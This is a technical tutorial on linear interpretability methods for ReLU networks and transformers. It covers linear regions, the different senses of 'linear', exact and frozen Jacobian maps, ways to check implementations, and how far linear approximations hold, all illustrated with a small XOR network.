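# Linear interpretability methods on piecewise-linear neural networks: how to use them and how to check them

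## Linear maps, nonlinearities and four meanings of "linear"

A deep neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a code for each word of a text, and passes it through a series of layers. Most layers multiply the numbers by a matrix of learned weights, which is a linear map, and then apply a simple nonlinear function to each result. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output, and many of their methods rely on the linear part of this computation. Some methods fit a linear readout to the network's internal numbers, some use derivatives to estimate the effect of a change, and some add a vector to the internal numbers and observe how the network's behaviour changes. People call all of these methods linear, but they rely on different facts about the network, so a result that is sound in one sense of "linear"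 can be wrong in another.

### A layer, its gates and its regions

A layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W, adds a constant vector b (the bias) and applies a nonlinearity g to every entry, so that h = g(Wx + b). The map from x to Wx + b is affine, though people loosely call it linear when the constant does not matter. The entries of h are the layer's activations, one for each unit.

Without g, a network with many layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Two layers in a row would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). This has one matrix and one constant, as a single layer does, and the same reduction works for any number of layers.

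The simplest common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit therefore multiplies z by a gate that is either on (1) or off (0). The list of all gate states at an input is the activation pattern, and a set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. A small network shows all of this at once:

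h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

Kang's *L2 deep feedforward networks* uses this textbook network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. No affine map can compute XOR, because every affine map f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), while for XOR the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

The output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂:

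| s | Gates of h₁ and h₂ | Output | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | off, off | y = 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 to 1 | on, off | y = s | (1, 1) |
| above 1 | on, on | y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s | (−1, −1) |

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs or to an internal activation. If there is only one output, it has one row. The neighbouring pieces agree at s = 0 and s = 1, so y is continuous, but the Jacobian jumps at both points. No input produces the fourth pattern of the two gates, off and on, because s would have to be below 0 and above 1 at once. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) works through a near-identical XOR network and also finds three regions and one pattern that no input can reach.

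ReLU networks of any size are continuous and piecewise affine. Affine maps and ReLU both have this property, and composing such functions preserves it. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi) gives this argument. Inside one region no gate changes, so the network reduces to a single affine map whose matrix is the Jacobian. Each region is a convex shape with flat sides, so it is also called a polytope. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the boundaries arise. Every first-layer unit cuts the input space along a hyperplane, and the boundaries of later units bend where they cross earlier ones.

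Conversely, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by some ReLU network. For a function of one variable, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) shows how to build a two-layer network from the two outermost slopes and the points where the line bends. Continuous piecewise-linear functions can approximate almost any well-behaved function as closely as one likes, so knowing that a network is piecewise linear tells us little about it. It is more useful to know how large the network's linear pieces are compared with the changes one wants to study.

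### What transformers change

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer carries one vector for each token (a word or part of a word) from layer to layer, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The addition is linear, but the layers are not piecewise linear, which you can see quickly by doubling their input.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This probability acts as a gate that varies continuously between 0 and 1 as z changes. GELU(1) is 0.84 and GELU(2) is 1.95, so doubling the input more than doubles the output, and the curve is not exactly straight on any interval. A SwiGLU unit computes two linear functions of the same vector, passes one through a smooth gate and multiplies the results. Where the gate is close to 1, doubling the vector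 roughly quadruples the output. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, so doubling its input has almost no effect on its output.

Attention moves information between tokens. Its output is a weighted sum of linear functions of the token vectors. The weights also depend on the input, because they come from a softmax (exponentials divided by their total) over products of those vectors.

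Such a transformer therefore has no linear regions in the strict sense. It still has a Jacobian, which gives a good approximation for small enough changes. Holding the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input gives the frozen linear map for that input. Black and colleagues develop their arguments about regions for ReLU, but expect them to carry over to GELU with "soft" polytopes.

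### Four claims under one word

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) used Google Scholar searches to count new papers that explicitly use the term "linear representation hypothesis", and found 2 from 2022 and 447 from 2025. It concludes that whether the hypothesis is true is not, by itself, a well-defined question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) calls the hypothesis a family of claims. Anyone who uses a linear method needs to distinguish four claims, only two of which belong to that family.

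Locally linear computation is a property of the function from an input or activation to an output, regardless of what those values represent. Near a point x, f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. This is exact for a ReLU network until a ReLU switches on or off, and approximate for a smooth network.

Linear representation is a claim about what an activation represents. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) models it as a function that assigns a number zᵢ to each text. The claim is that an activation equals z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where aᵢ is the vector for feature i and zᵢ is the feature's strength. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) emphasizes two properties, that features combine by addition and that scaling represents intensity, and does not require features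 to be one-dimensional. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a simpler version, a sum of one vector per concept, which implies nothing about scaling because it has no feature strengths.

Linear accessibility goes the other way, from activation to feature, and holds if some affine map recovers the feature's value. Garg and colleagues require a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation is within a tolerance ε of zᵢ on every input in a stated set. Lee and colleagues propose a similar condition that uses average loss instead of the worst case, but they call it "linearly represented". The two papers, both from the same year, therefore use nearly the same words for different claims. Lee and colleagues also want every such claim to specify its model, layer, feature and data, since it may hold for one combination and fail for another.

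Linear response means that doubling an intervention doubles its effect, and that the effect of two interventions made together is the sum of their separate effects. This follows from local linearity for tiny changes, but experimenters have to check it for changes of the size they actually make.

### Where the claims come apart

When x₁ = x₂ = 0.2 in the example network, s and y are both 0.4. Raising either input alone by 0.5 raises y by 0.5. Raising both by 0.5 brings s to 1.4, past the second gate, where y is 0.6, so the joint effect is 0.2 instead of 1. The Jacobian at the starting point is exact, but the joint change is large enough to leave the region where it applies. Similarly, the Jacobian is zero at s = −0.5, but raising s by 1 raises y from 0 to 0.5.

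Black and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in an image classifier. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

Whether the response is linear also depends on where the intervention is made. In the example, y is an exactly linear function of h₁ and h₂, so it responds linearly to a change of any size made after the ReLUs. The comparable place in a language model is just before the final linear map to output scores. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems behind linear representation cover only this last layer, while most of the strongest experimental results come from middle layers.

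Linear accessibility also depends on which layer the probe reads. XOR is not linearly accessible from the inputs (x₁, x₂), for the reason about corners given earlier, but it is accessible from the hidden units (h₁, h₂), using the network's own output weights (1, −2) as the probe vector. On the four corners, the hidden vector is (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). This equals XOR·(1,0) + AND·(2,1), where AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so linear representation holds here as well.

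But XOR now has two different vectors. Its representation vector, which it adds to the activation, is (1,0), and the probe vector that reads it is (1,−2), 63 degrees away. The probe vector must be orthogonal to AND's representation vector, (2,1), so that AND doesn't affect the XOR reading. Garg and colleagues give the same condition for two features, "cat" and "happy": each probe vector must be orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector, but the two representation vectors need not be orthogonal to each other. Steering with a probe vector can therefore change the readings of other features. Adding (1,0) to the hidden vector raises the XOR reading by 1 and doesn't change the AND reading, which is h₂. Adding (1,−2) raises the XOR reading by 5 and lowers the AND reading by 2.

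Even the 63-degree angle depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. If we multiply the weights and bias of h₂ by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, y stays the same for every input, but the XOR probe becomes (1,−0.2), only 11 degrees from (1,0). Yao and colleagues show that, in general, when an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of an activation, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The cosine between the two is meaningful only after we fix a geometry. They find the problem especially serious for query and key vectors, from which attention computes its weights, because ordinary attention allows any such change to their coordinates without changing the model's function.

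The choice of features is not unique either. The same four hidden vectors also equal COUNT·(1,0) + AND·(0,1), where COUNT is the number of inputs that are on. Both decompositions are exact, but sparse autoencoders are designed to keep few features active at a time, which would favour XOR and AND because they are never on together.

Linear representation can hold without linear accessibility when features are in superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along non-orthogonal directions. For example, a single number h = z₁ − z₂ can store two features that are each 0 or 1, with at most one on. ReLU(h) recovers z₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers z₂. No affine map recovers z₁, because it would have to be 0 at h = −1 and h = 0 but 1 at h = 1. The affine map with the smallest worst-case error, h/2 + 1/4, is off by 1/4 in all three cases. A cut-off at 1/2 still classifies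 them correctly, so the failure would show up in a probe's error but not in its accuracy.

Garg and colleagues bounded how many dimensions linear decoding needs when there are many features. A probe's reading of feature i is the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all features j, and every term with j ≠ i is interference. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active on any input. Up to constant factors, k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice if any decoding algorithm is allowed. Linear decoding needs at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and k²·log m is enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed when any decoder is allowed, and roughly quadruples them when the decoder must be linear. Even with linear decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adding one ReLU fixed the small example above, but Garg and colleagues show that giving probes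 a bias and an activation function does not significantly raise capacity in general.

A feature can be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. Suppose the activation is (x, x²) and the feature is x. The linear probe (1, 0) recovers x exactly. But moving x from 1 to 2 requires adding (1, 3) to the activation, and moving it from 2 to 3 requires adding (1, 5), so no single steering vector gives the right activation in both cases.

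A probe may also read a feature that the network does not use. If the example network had a third unit, ReLU(x₁), with output weight zero, a probe could read x₁ from it whenever x₁ is positive, but changing the unit would never affect y. For this reason, Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and only an intervention can establish use.

### Which method needs which claim

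A probe is an affine map trained to predict a feature from an activation. Gradient attribution scores each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and reruns the later layers. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient, without a rerun for each component. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to activations to change behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An attribution graph links such dictionary features by their linear effects on one another. The Jacobian lens interprets an intermediate activation by applying a Jacobian, averaged over many inputs, in place of the later layers.

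Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors by assuming linear representation. If that assumption is false for a given model, layer and feature, the measurements are still valid observations, but the reason for using a linear method is weaker. In the table, "yes" means that the usual interpretation of a method's output depends on the claim.

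| Method | Locally linear computation | Linear representation | Linear accessibility | Linear response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient attribution | Yes | No | No | Only if the score stands for the effect of removing an input |
| Attribution patching | Yes | No | No | Yes, over the whole distance between the two activations |
| Steering vector | No | Yes, since one vector has to serve many inputs | No | Only for predicting the effect of strength or of combined vectors |
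| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes, with few features active at once | Yes, apart from the encoder's nonlinearity | Only for steering with its features |
| Attribution graph | Yes, with attention and normalisation frozen | Yes | Yes, apart from the encoder's nonlinearity | Only for predicting interventions |
| Jacobian lens | Yes, with similar Jacobians across inputs | No | Yes, since one map has to read every input | Yes, over the length of the whole activation |

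## Computing the linear map a network applies to one input

For a ReLU network, one forward pass is enough to find the affine map that applies to an input. The pass shows which gates are on, and with those fixed, you can compute the map by matrix multiplication. For a transformer, a forward pass does not determine a single such map, so you first have to choose which parts of the computation to hold fixed. Unlike the Jacobian, the resulting map does not describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, because those changes can also alter the parts you held fixed.

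### The exact map of a ReLU network

1. Run the input through the network and record, for every hidden unit, whether its value before the ReLU is positive.
2. In each layer's weight matrix and bias vector, set the rows of the units that are off to zero.
3. Multiply the matrices together, from the first layer to the last.
4. Multiply each bias vector by all the later matrices and add up the results.

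Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with the gates of layer k on its diagonal. DₖWₖ is then the weight matrix with the rows of closed units set to zero. For a network with two hidden layers the result is

f(x) = Ax + c
A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁
c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

and deeper networks add factors in the same way. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the formula for any depth.

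In the XOR network, both rows of W₁ are (1, 1), b₁ is (0, −1), W₂ is (1, −2) and b₂ is 0. At (0.6, 0.2) the two units receive 0.8 and −0.2, so the first is on and the second is off. Zeroing the second row gives A = (1, 1) and c = 0. The map is y = x₁ + x₂, and the output is 0.8. At (0.9, 0.6) the units receive 1.5 and 0.5, so both are on. Then A = (1, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the second unit's bias contributes (−2)(−1) = 2 to c. The map is y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, and the output is 0.5.

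The Jacobian jumps at a boundary such as x₁ + x₂ = 1. Software has to use the map from one side or the other there, so two correct programs can return different matrices.

The same procedure covers most layers of an image network. A convolution is a matrix with repeated entries. Batch normalisation uses stored statistics after training, so it is affine. A skip connection adds the identity matrix to the layer's own matrix. For max pooling, you record which entry was the largest. A final softmax is not piecewise linear, so the map stops at the scores that go into it.

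Inside a region, A is the Jacobian of f at x, so you can compute it with automatic differentiation and rarely need to multiply the matrices by hand. Then c is f(x) − Ax. For a single output, one backward pass gives the corresponding row of A.

### What the exact maps look like in trained networks

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this calculation into an interpretation method called OpenBox. It records each training input's activation pattern and computes a map whenever the pattern is new. It also handles other piecewise-linear activation functions by giving each unit a slope and an intercept instead of a gate. The same running products express every unit's input as an affine function of x, so OpenBox also returns the inequalities that define each region. Their coefficients show which input features put an example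 in that region rather than a neighbouring one.

Chu and colleagues tested the method on small networks that classify 28-by-28 pictures of clothing. A network with ten hidden units has at most 1,024 activation patterns. They found 78 patterns in the network that separates ankle boots from bags, and 23 in the one that separates coats from pullovers. On 600 test images per task, the OpenBox maps matched the network's predictions exactly. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on perturbed copies of an input, gave different predictions, some outside the range from 0 to 1. For about half of the images, the nearest neighbour lay in the same region and so had an identical explanation.

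The agreement with the network follows from the algebra, so it confirms little beyond the code being correct. The coefficients may still be hard to read. Chu and colleagues describe the coefficients for coats and pullovers as cluttered. When they retrained the network with non-negative and sparse weights, the coefficients highlighted collars and shoulders, and test accuracy barely changed (0.867 against 0.868).

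A larger problem is that a map may apply to almost no data. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on about 7,900 credit records (80% of a set of 9,871). They found 7,423 different maps, nearly one per record, and 98.2% of the regions contained either a single record or records of a single class. Each map is still exactly what the network computes in its region, but so little data constrains the coefficients that Sudjianto and colleagues question their reliability. They merge small regions into larger neighbours before interpreting the maps.

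A region's linear map may be useless outside that region, even if the region contains many training points. In one network trained to tell apart two concentric circles of points, the largest region contained 62 training points. Its map ranked a point of one class above a point of the other 74% of the time within the region, but 50% of the time over the whole training set, which is no better than chance.

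### Networks without biases

The constant c makes it hard to divide an output among the inputs, because it doesn't belong to any of them. At (0.9, 0.6) in the XOR network, the products of coefficient and input (the scores that gradient-times-input attribution uses) add up to −1.5, but the output is 0.5 because c is 2.

One remedy is to build the network without biases. ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so a ReLU network without biases satisfies f(αx) = αf(x), which makes it homogeneous of degree 1. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives J(x)x = f(x), so the Jacobian alone reproduces the output. The XOR network is not homogeneous, since doubling (0.6, 0.2) changes its output from 0.8 to 0.4 instead of 1.6.

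*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie et al., 2019) uses this property in networks that remove noise from images. Each pixel of the cleaned image is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, and one row of the Jacobian holds the weights. Displaying that row as an image shows the filter that the network applied at that pixel. In all the architectures compared, the bias-free versions also did well at noise levels outside the training range, where the versions with biases did poorly.

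For a network's output to scale in proportion to its input under positive scaling, the network must have no bias vectors, and no other layer can add a constant or break the scaling. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) lists its network's requirements: no additive bias in any layer, a linear output layer, LeakyReLU activations (which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead of zero), and batch normalisation that divides by a stored standard deviation but subtracts no mean. Using GELU activations would break the scaling.

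### Freezing a transformer at one input

Many open-weight language models also have no biases in their linear layers, but their normalisation, smooth gates and attention are not homogeneous of degree 1. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, handles these nonlinear operations by treating part of each one as a constant when differentiating. This uses a standard automatic differentiation command, usually called detach, that leaves a value unchanged but makes its derivative zero, so the model's derivatives change but its output does not.

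1. In normalisation, detach the number that the vector is divided by. What remains is multiplication by a constant.
2. In an activation function of the form z·g(z), detach g(z). For Swish, which is z·sigmoid(z), this means detaching the sigmoid. For GELU it means detaching the probability that multiplies z. In a SwiGLU unit, Swish(Wx) multiplies Zx entry by entry, and Golden detaches all of Swish(Wx).
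3. In attention, detach the softmax weights. The output is then a fixed weighted sum of the value vectors, which are linear functions of the token vectors.
4. Differentiate the final vector y with respect to the embedding xᵢ of every input token (the vector that represents the token when it enters the model).

The result is the frozen linear map, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. It has one matrix Jᵢ⁺ per token, and

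y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + Jₙ⁺xₙ.

Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding but depends on the whole text. Attribution graphs hold attention and normalisation fixed in the same way.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the first version of Golden's paper, covers Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, with models as large as a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. It reports a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The later version reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, on models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as you would expect if the equation is exact and the only error comes from rounding.

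Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gives a result far from the output. A single normalisation layer shows why. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 3.54 for (3, 4), and returns (0.85, 1.13). The frozen map holds this divisor fixed, so it multiplies (3, 4) by 1/3.54 and reproduces the output. The Jacobian times (3, 4) is zero, because scaling the vector up doesn't change the output. Both maps are correct, but only the frozen map is meant to reproduce the output without an added constant.

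Golden then took the singular value decomposition of each matrix, which expresses the matrix as a sum of terms. To apply a term, you take the input's component along one direction, multiply it by a number (the singular value), and place the result along an output direction. To summarise how many terms matter, Golden used the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so one term was far larger than the rest.

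For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading input directions were close to the embeddings of "bridge", "Marin", "is" and some unrelated words, and the leading output directions matched candidate next words such as "most" and "first". In Qwen 3 14B, the output directions of the early layers were unintelligible, but words about bridges and roads were clear by layer 25. For the phrase "The broken", the second output direction in Qwen 3 4B matched the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Golden found this kind of cross-lingual match in 38 of 100 phrases.

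Computing the full set of matrices takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B. For longer texts, Golden computes only the singular vectors with the largest singular values, without forming the matrices. This worked on Gemma 3 4B for 16 vectors per token and texts of up to 100 tokens.

### Why exact reconstruction is weak evidence

For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) maps x to y exactly, yet it contains no information about the network except that output. An error of 10⁻¹³ on one input is therefore not strong evidence that a language model is linear. The frozen map is more interesting than this matrix only because it is built from the network's own weights. The argument for using it has to rest on that construction, since both matrices reproduce the output with negligible error.

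The frozen map also holds at only one input. Golden writes that the map will be extremely different a short distance away, and calls the model "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. That is a fair reply if you only want to describe how the model produced one output. It doesn't justify using the map to predict what would happen if a word were different, because changing a word also changes the gates and attention weights.

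Swish applied to a single number shows the difference between the two maps. At x = 1, the output is 0.731, the frozen slope is 0.731 and the derivative is 0.928. Only the frozen slope gives the exact output when multiplied by x. But the derivative better predicts how the output changes. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094, while the derivative predicts 0.093 and the frozen slope predicts 0.073. At x = −2, the two slopes have opposite signs. The frozen slope is 0.119 and the derivative is −0.091, and a small increase in x lowers the output. With ReLU, the two slopes are equal everywhere except at zero, so the distinction doesn't come up for a plain ReLU network.

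| Map | Question it answers | Reproduces the output | Predicts a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact affine map of a ReLU network | What function does the network apply in this region? | Yes, with its constant | Yes, until a gate switches |
| Frozen linear map | How do the inputs add up to this output if gates, attention weights and normalisation stay fixed? | Yes, plus a constant if the layers have biases | No, in general |
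| Jacobian of a smooth network | How does the output respond to a tiny change? | Only if you add f(x) − Jx | Yes |

Different choices of what to detach also give different frozen maps. Take a SwiGLU unit that computes Swish(x₁)·x₂ at the point (1, 2), where the output is 1.462. Detaching Swish(x₁), as Golden does, gives the map (0, 0.731), which attributes the whole output to x₂. Detaching sigmoid(x₁)·x₂ gives (1.462, 0), which attributes all of it to x₁. Both maps reproduce the output exactly at this point, and so does their average. The true derivative is (1.855, 0.731), so a small change in either input changes the output. Similarly, the usual choice in attention attributes to a token the content that its value vector supplies, but not its effect on where attention goes.

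A matrix with a low stable rank can still need its smaller terms to reproduce the output for a particular input. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, the same as Golden's average for Qwen. But it maps the input (0, 5) to (0, 5), which comes entirely from the smaller term. Applying only a few terms to the actual embeddings and comparing the result with the model's output shows whether those terms are enough.

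Golden's steering results are a different kind of evidence because they come from changing the model's computation. Golden computed the frozen map up to a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show of that name. Golden takes this as validation that the map captures semantic content. The published examples are pilot results, with one prompt for each of three models. A matrix dominated by one term maps most inputs to multiples of nearly the same vector, so the method may work much like adding an ordinary steering vector. Comparing it directly with a steering vector would show whether the matrix contributes anything more.

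### Checking an implementation

To check A and c for a ReLU network, you can compare Ax + c with the network's output at x, then use the same A and c at a second input with the same activation pattern. The second test matters more because if you computed c as f(x) − Ax, even a wrong A passes the first. In the XOR network, the map computed at (0.6, 0.2) should give 0.6 at (0.5, 0.1).

A frozen map can be checked in two steps. The first is to confirm that adding the detach commands left the model's output unchanged. The second is to compare the sum of the Jᵢ⁺xᵢ with y, in 32-bit and again in 64-bit arithmetic. If the error isn't smaller in 64-bit, there is probably a missing detach or an omitted bias. One forward-mode differentiation pass in the direction of the embeddings gives the sum without computing the full matrices. If fast attention code doesn't expose the softmax weights, detaching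 the queries and keys has the same effect as detaching those weights.

You can test the matrices by saving the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors from the original input, running the model on different embeddings with those saved values held fixed, and checking that the output equals the matrices times the new embeddings. Unlike the reconstruction test, this would catch a matrix such as yxᵀ/(xᵀx), which maps the original input x to the correct output y but is generally wrong for other embeddings.

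One can check the ordinary Jacobian J by moving the input x slightly in a random direction v and comparing (f(x + εv) − f(x − εv))/(2ε) with Jv, preferably in 64-bit arithmetic. The same test is also worth running on the frozen map, which should fail it on a transformer. If the frozen map passes, the detach commands have had no effect.

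## Measuring how far from an input the linear map holds

The affine map that a ReLU network applies to an input stays exact until the first gate switches. After that, it may still be a good approximation, or it may be useless. You can calculate the distance from the input to the first switch using the weights, but to find out how far the map remains a good approximation, you have to change the input and rerun the network. Most language models have smooth gates, so there is no exact region to measure, and you can only test how far the approximation holds.

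### How many regions a network has

A network with N hidden ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, and deep networks can be built to have very many regions, for example by chaining copies of the XOR network. As the sum s goes from 0 to 2, the XOR network's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two linear pieces. If we double this output and use it as the sum s in a second copy, each piece covers the full range from 0 to 2, so the second copy produces four pieces. Ten copies chained this way have 20 hidden units and produce 1,024 pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a general version of this construction, in which L layers of n units produce nᴸ regions.

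*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the largest number of regions a ReLU network can have grows at least exponentially with the number of layers. If the same units are all in one layer, the number grows only polynomially. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) extends a similar result to transformers, which can approximate piecewise-linear functions whose number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

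Typical networks have far fewer regions along any line. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network built to compute a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth. Most of the teeth disappeared. To produce so many pieces, a unit's input must cross zero many times along a line, switching the unit on and off, and this rarely happens with random weights. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialised network the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started at about one region per unit, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying close to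 the number of units throughout.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick did the same for planes and found about N²/2 regions, where N is the number of units. For a network with three layers of 20 units, that is 1,800 regions, compared with 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) conceivable activation patterns. Training on random data, which should favor networks with many regions, did not raise the number much. The title can mislead because these small counts are for low-dimensional slices of the input space. For inputs with d dimensions, their bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T is a constant and N is at least d. With 60 units and 784 pixels, N is less than d, and the bound is 2⁶⁰. The counts for slices are still the relevant ones for most interventions, which move an activation along a line or within a plane.

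Hanin and Rolnick call a set of inputs with the same activation pattern an activation region, and use "linear region" for a piece on which the Jacobian is constant. The two differ when, for example, every unit in a late layer is off, so units switching on or off in earlier layers don't affect the output. For almost all choices of weights, most activation regions have different Jacobians, and the number of activation regions is close to the number of linear regions.

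### The distance to the nearest boundary

Let zᵢ(x) be the input to unit i's ReLU, including the bias. Inside a region, zᵢ is an affine function of x, so its zero set is a flat surface at distance |zᵢ(x)| / ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ from x. Hanin and Rolnick note that the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these distances over all units. At (0.6, 0.2) in the XOR network, the two ReLU inputs are 0.8 and −0.2, and both gradients are (1, 1), with length 1.41. The distances are 0.57 and 0.14, so the nearest boundary is 0.14 away.

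This is a worst case over all directions, but you will usually have one direction v in mind. Along v, unit i switches after a step of −zᵢ(x) / (∇zᵢ(x)·v), if that number is positive, and the smallest positive value across units gives the first switch. One forward-mode differentiation pass computes the products ∇zᵢ(x)·v for every unit. In the example, you can raise x₁ by 0.2 or lower it by 0.8 before a gate switches. If you raise x₁ and lower x₂ by the same amount, no gate ever switches.

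Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to the nearest boundary in their MNIST networks at 10,000 points drawn to match the mean and variance of the training data. The average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of hidden units. For a network with 192 hidden units, that is about 0.002 to 0.008. Points from the training and test sets gave similar results.

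A region size measured at one checkpoint may not apply to a later one, because longer training can change the density of region boundaries near the data. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the average of this density when the biases carry a little random noise. Each unit that can affect the output contributes the length of its gradient times the probability density of the noise placing its boundary at the input. They trained a network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, and its local complexity dropped late in training. The average length of the output's gradient also fell, and the network became harder to fool with adversarial changes to the images. They prove that local complexity limits the average gradient length, but the limit depends on other quantities that change during training, and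 they say it may not fully explain what they observed. Hanin and Rolnick trained for only 20 epochs (passes through the data), so their nearly constant counts don't contradict this late drop.

### Why counting boundaries does not measure error

Suppose you move a distance t from x in direction v and cross boundaries at distances t₁, t₂ and so on. At each crossing the slope along v changes by some amount cᵢ. For a ReLU network with a single output, the error of the linear prediction is exactly

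f(x + tv) − f(x) − t·J(x)v = c₁(t − t₁) + c₂(t − t₂) + …

The number of crossings affects the error only through this sum. If you raise x₁ by 1 from (0.6, 0.2), you cross one boundary, after 0.2, and the slope changes from 1 to −1. The error is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, because the linear map predicts 1.8 and the network returns 0.2. If another network starts with the same slope but has 100 evenly spaced boundaries over the same distance, each adding 0.001 to the slope, its error is only 0.05. Slope changes of opposite sign can cancel, and a late change contributes less than an early one of the same size. In a smooth network, the sum becomes an integral of the second derivative along the path, weighted by the remaining distance.

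A small region is therefore weak evidence against a linear approximation, and the number of gates that switch during an intervention is a poor estimate of the approximation's error. The activation pattern may still carry information about the input, which is the reason for clustering activations by pattern.

### Plateaus and jumps in language models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how a language model's output changes along a straight line between two real activations. They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, giving vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value they measured how far the final residual vector had moved from its original position, and divided by the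 distance at α = 1. A linear response would make this curve a straight line. (A straight line doesn't prove that the response is linear, because the output could change direction while moving away at a constant rate.)

Janiak and colleagues used Qwen2 and OLMo models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. One pair of dissimilar prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For such pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was almost flat at first, jumped sharply and then flattened out again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and later work calls them activation plateaus.

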